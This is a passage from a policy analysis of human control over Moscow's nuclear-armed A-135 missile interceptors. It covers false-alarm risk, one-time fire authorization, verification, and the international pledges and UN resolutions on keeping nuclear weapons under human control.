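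Podvig does not raise this possibility, and the designers may have prevented it. They knew that interceptors would explode over Moscow in a real attack, so they may have built sensors that could tell a small explosion high in the air from a large one near the ground. Officers could also have compared the time and place of an explosion with the record of interceptor launches. But these checks would have to work within minutes, while everyone involved believed an attack was under way.

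The United States might also misread a mistaken launch. Its satellites could probably detect the flash. Analysts should be able to tell that Russia had not launched a strike, because the 53T6 burns for only four seconds while an intercontinental missile burns for minutes, but they would still have to explain a nuclear explosion over the Russian capital. If they concluded that Moscow thought it was under attack, the United States might expect Russian retaliation and put its forces on higher alert, which the Russian warning network could then detect.

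Russian doctrine adds to this danger. According to Podvig, the 2020 version allows the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. He doubts that the basic procedure has changed since Soviet times, but says a real move towards launching on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Commanders would then face more pressure to act during the confusion after a mistaken interception.

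The difference between defence and attack is a good reason to delegate the firing of conventional interceptors. It is a weaker reason to delegate the firing of nuclear ones, especially in a crisis, which is the only time Russia would be likely to arm them.

### Whether one decision to enable fire is enough

Safeguard's designers let one human authorization cover every later shot, and the designers of Moscow's system may have done the same. The argument for this arrangement is that the officer who enables the system has already decided to use nuclear weapons, and the computers only carry out that decision, much as a timer carries out the decision of the person who set it.

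A timer is predictable, but the officer at Sofrino would not know what the system was going to fire at. If the order came at the start of a crisis, the officer would know only that war seemed possible. If it came after a satellite warning, the officer would know the rough number of launches and their direction. Even once the Don-2N was tracking objects, the officer would not know which of them the computers would label as warheads when they reached the atmosphere. The officer approves a rule for choosing targets, so the quality of the decision depends on how well the officer understands that rule and how it can fail.

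In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) warns about a similar problem with artificial intelligence. He is less worried about machines launching nuclear weapons, which he thinks governments can forbid fairly easily, than about leaders placing false confidence in the output of machines. He writes that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are short of time and under stress. An officer at Sofrino would be under the same pressure, even though fixed rules produced the labels he was looking at.

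The risk also grows with the time that permission lasts. Tyurin's figures for the A-35M's radars, one false target per 500 hours at first and later less than one in seven months (about 5,100 hours), allow a rough calculation. If false targets occur at random, the chance of at least one while the system is enabled is:

chance = 1 − e^(−hours enabled ÷ average hours between false targets)

| Time enabled | One false target per 500 hours | One per 5,100 hours |
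|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One day | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Ten days | 38% | 4.6% |

These figures show how much the timing of the decision to enable fire matters. An officer who enables fire after a credible warning takes a risk several hundred times smaller than one who enables it at the start of a ten-day crisis, although each has made one decision. The figures are not the chances of a nuclear accident, because a separate radar at the firing complex would also have had to find the target, and the rate for the A-135 is not public.

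Rules on landmines provide a precedent for limiting how long a weapon may act without human control. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. Designers could make permission to fire interceptors expire in the same way, for example after 40 minutes unless an officer renewed it. But a second wave of missiles could arrive just after the permission lapsed, when the officer might be dead or out of contact.

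Whether anyone can withdraw the permission also matters. The army command cancelled the January 1978 alarm only seven minutes before the supposed impact. An officer who had enabled fire when that alarm began would have needed a way to reverse the decision, and the time to use it. Safeguard's operators could withdraw the nuclear authority and hold fire. In Khodarenok's account of missile defence, every switch and lever is blocked once the combat cycle starts, which would make withdrawal impossible.

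A single enabling decision therefore seems defensible as human control when an officer makes it on evidence of an actual attack, the permission lasts only a short time, and the officer can reverse it. It is much harder to defend if the permission lasts for days or cannot be withdrawn. It is unknown which description fits the A-135.

### What outsiders could verify

Nobody could tell by looking at the control room whether a launch requires an officer to press a button, because software can make the same button either necessary or ineffective. Someone sceptical of any agreement could object that foreigners will therefore never know who authorizes a launch, so a promise about it is worthless. But other parts of the system would be easier to check.

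Inspectors could find out whether the interceptors carry nuclear warheads. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, counted warheads and used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. A similar visit to the five launch sites could confirm that the silos held no warheads on that day. Inspectors or cameras would also have to watch the warhead store at Borovsk, because trucks could bring warheads from there to the sites within a few hours.

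Foreign satellites or listening stations could probably detect the Don-2N's change from low to full power, so they may be able to tell when the system enters combat mode. They could not distinguish a test from a real alert, but Russia could announce its tests in advance.

Enabling fire would be hard to verify if it happens only in software. Even if Russia showed inspectors the program, they could not be sure that the same version would be running the next day. A physical switch like the one Safeguard had in each missile's cell would be easier to verify. Inspectors could see that the firing circuit was open and that only a separate coded signal could close it. They still would not know who was allowed to send the signal, but they would know that the fire-control computers could not launch the missile on their own. It is unclear whether the A-135 has such a switch.

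Whether an officer approves each shot would be the hardest step to check. Russia could invite observers to an exercise in which an officer approved each launch, but it could stage the exercise or use a different mode in war. Recordings from many past exercises would be harder to fake, and a system like Safeguard's monitor would produce them routinely. But these recordings would also contain the performance data that Russia has most reason to hide.

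A public declaration would take less effort than any of this, but it would be easier to break. It could still have some effect, because it would give the crews a standard to train to, and a later leak could show that it was false. But an enemy who knew that no interceptor could leave its silo without an officer's permission would have another reason to strike Sofrino first. Russia may prefer to leave it unclear whether permission is required, and Khodarenok's claim of complete autonomy helps keep it unclear whether or not the claim is true.

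### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

In a 2022 UN working paper, the United Kingdom, France and the United States undertook to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention artificial intelligence. He also found that an early draft of an American declaration on military artificial intelligence contained nearly the same sentence, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

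China and the United States agreed on a shorter statement when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Peru on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan describes the consensus behind such statements as encouraging but non-binding.

"Use" or "employment" may not include firing a nuclear-armed interceptor. In the ordinary sense of the words it does, since a nuclear charge explodes for a military purpose. The coded message that released the American Safeguard system's interceptors was called the Nuclear Employment Authority, which supports this reading. American doctrine, as Shanahan quotes it, also defines nuclear command and control as presidential authority over "nuclear weapon operations", which is broad enough to include defensive ones. But people who talk about nuclear use usually mean an attack on another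 country. None of the four states is known to have nuclear-armed interceptors today, so their officials had little reason to consider the question.

A single order enabling the interceptors to fire would probably satisfy the formula that Biden and Xi agreed on. The formula requires human control over "the decision", and a person who enables the interceptors has decided to use them. It doesn't specify how late or how specific the decision has to be, so an order given days before any attack would meet the wording as well as one given after a confirmed launch.

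The 2022 promise is stricter because it covers the actions that inform and execute a decision. In the A-135, computers label an object as a warhead, choose an interceptor and launch it. If those count as critical actions, a person would have to be involved in them too, and enabling fire in advance would not be enough. But a government could answer that the "sovereign decision" is the leadership's permission, which early warning informs and an officer executes by enabling the system, and the text supports that reading too.

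American law is similarly ambiguous. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as national policy that artificial intelligence should not weaken the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Sending Safeguard's release message would have met that requirement, but a fully automatic link from the early-warning radars to the interceptors would not, unless permission given in advance counts as positive human action.

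The most detailed text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of the systems through which states command their nuclear arsenals, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers older systems with fixed rules. If the A-135's command post counts as a nuclear command system, as it should while the interceptors are nuclear, the paragraph applies to it. "Oversight" also suggests that someone should be able to follow the engagement and intervene, which an officer facing blocked controls could not do.

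The second paragraph is narrower. It urges nuclear-armed states to declare that command systems that integrate artificial intelligence "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Since the A-135 runs on fixed rules, Russia could say that the system contains no artificial intelligence and so is not covered. The states are also asked to inform other countries only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", which would allow Russia to keep its firing procedure secret.

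The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, so China must have abstained.

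Britain and France voted against a resolution that takes note of their own promise of human control, so a vote against it does not prove that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Some governments may have objected to other states making demands about their arsenals, or to the resolution's support for complete nuclear disarmament. Russia's vote should be read with the same caution, but the resolution lists declarations by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and none by Russia. Karakayev's remark that the missile forces' command system is not automatic is a commander's description of his own service, which is much less than a national commitment.

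The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons, as reported in Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### Russia and the talks on autonomous weapons

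Russia has opposed new international rules on military artificial intelligence more generally. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a separate resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the opponents as Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The resolution mainly called for further efforts and a three-day meeting, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The American delegation said it feared a global regime with central control over the technology.

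In the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Russian delegates have argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, that a new treaty is unnecessary, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russian working papers define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system, other than ordnance, that carries out its missions without any operator involvement. The A-135 would probably fall outside that definition even if its launches are automatic, because an interceptor is ordnance and an officer who enables fire is an operator.

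The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block an agreement. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states then proposed formally negotiating rules. At the conference in November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, the Associated Press reported, though activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

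Even a strong treaty from these talks might not cover Moscow's interceptors, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. As long as the 53T6 carries a nuclear charge, Russia could say that it belongs in discussions of nuclear arms, where the existing pledges were written mainly with attack in mind. If Russia replaces the charge with a conventional one, a mistaken launch would be much less dangerous, but the same missile, perhaps with the same software, would become a subject for the autonomous weapons talks and could come under any rules they produce.
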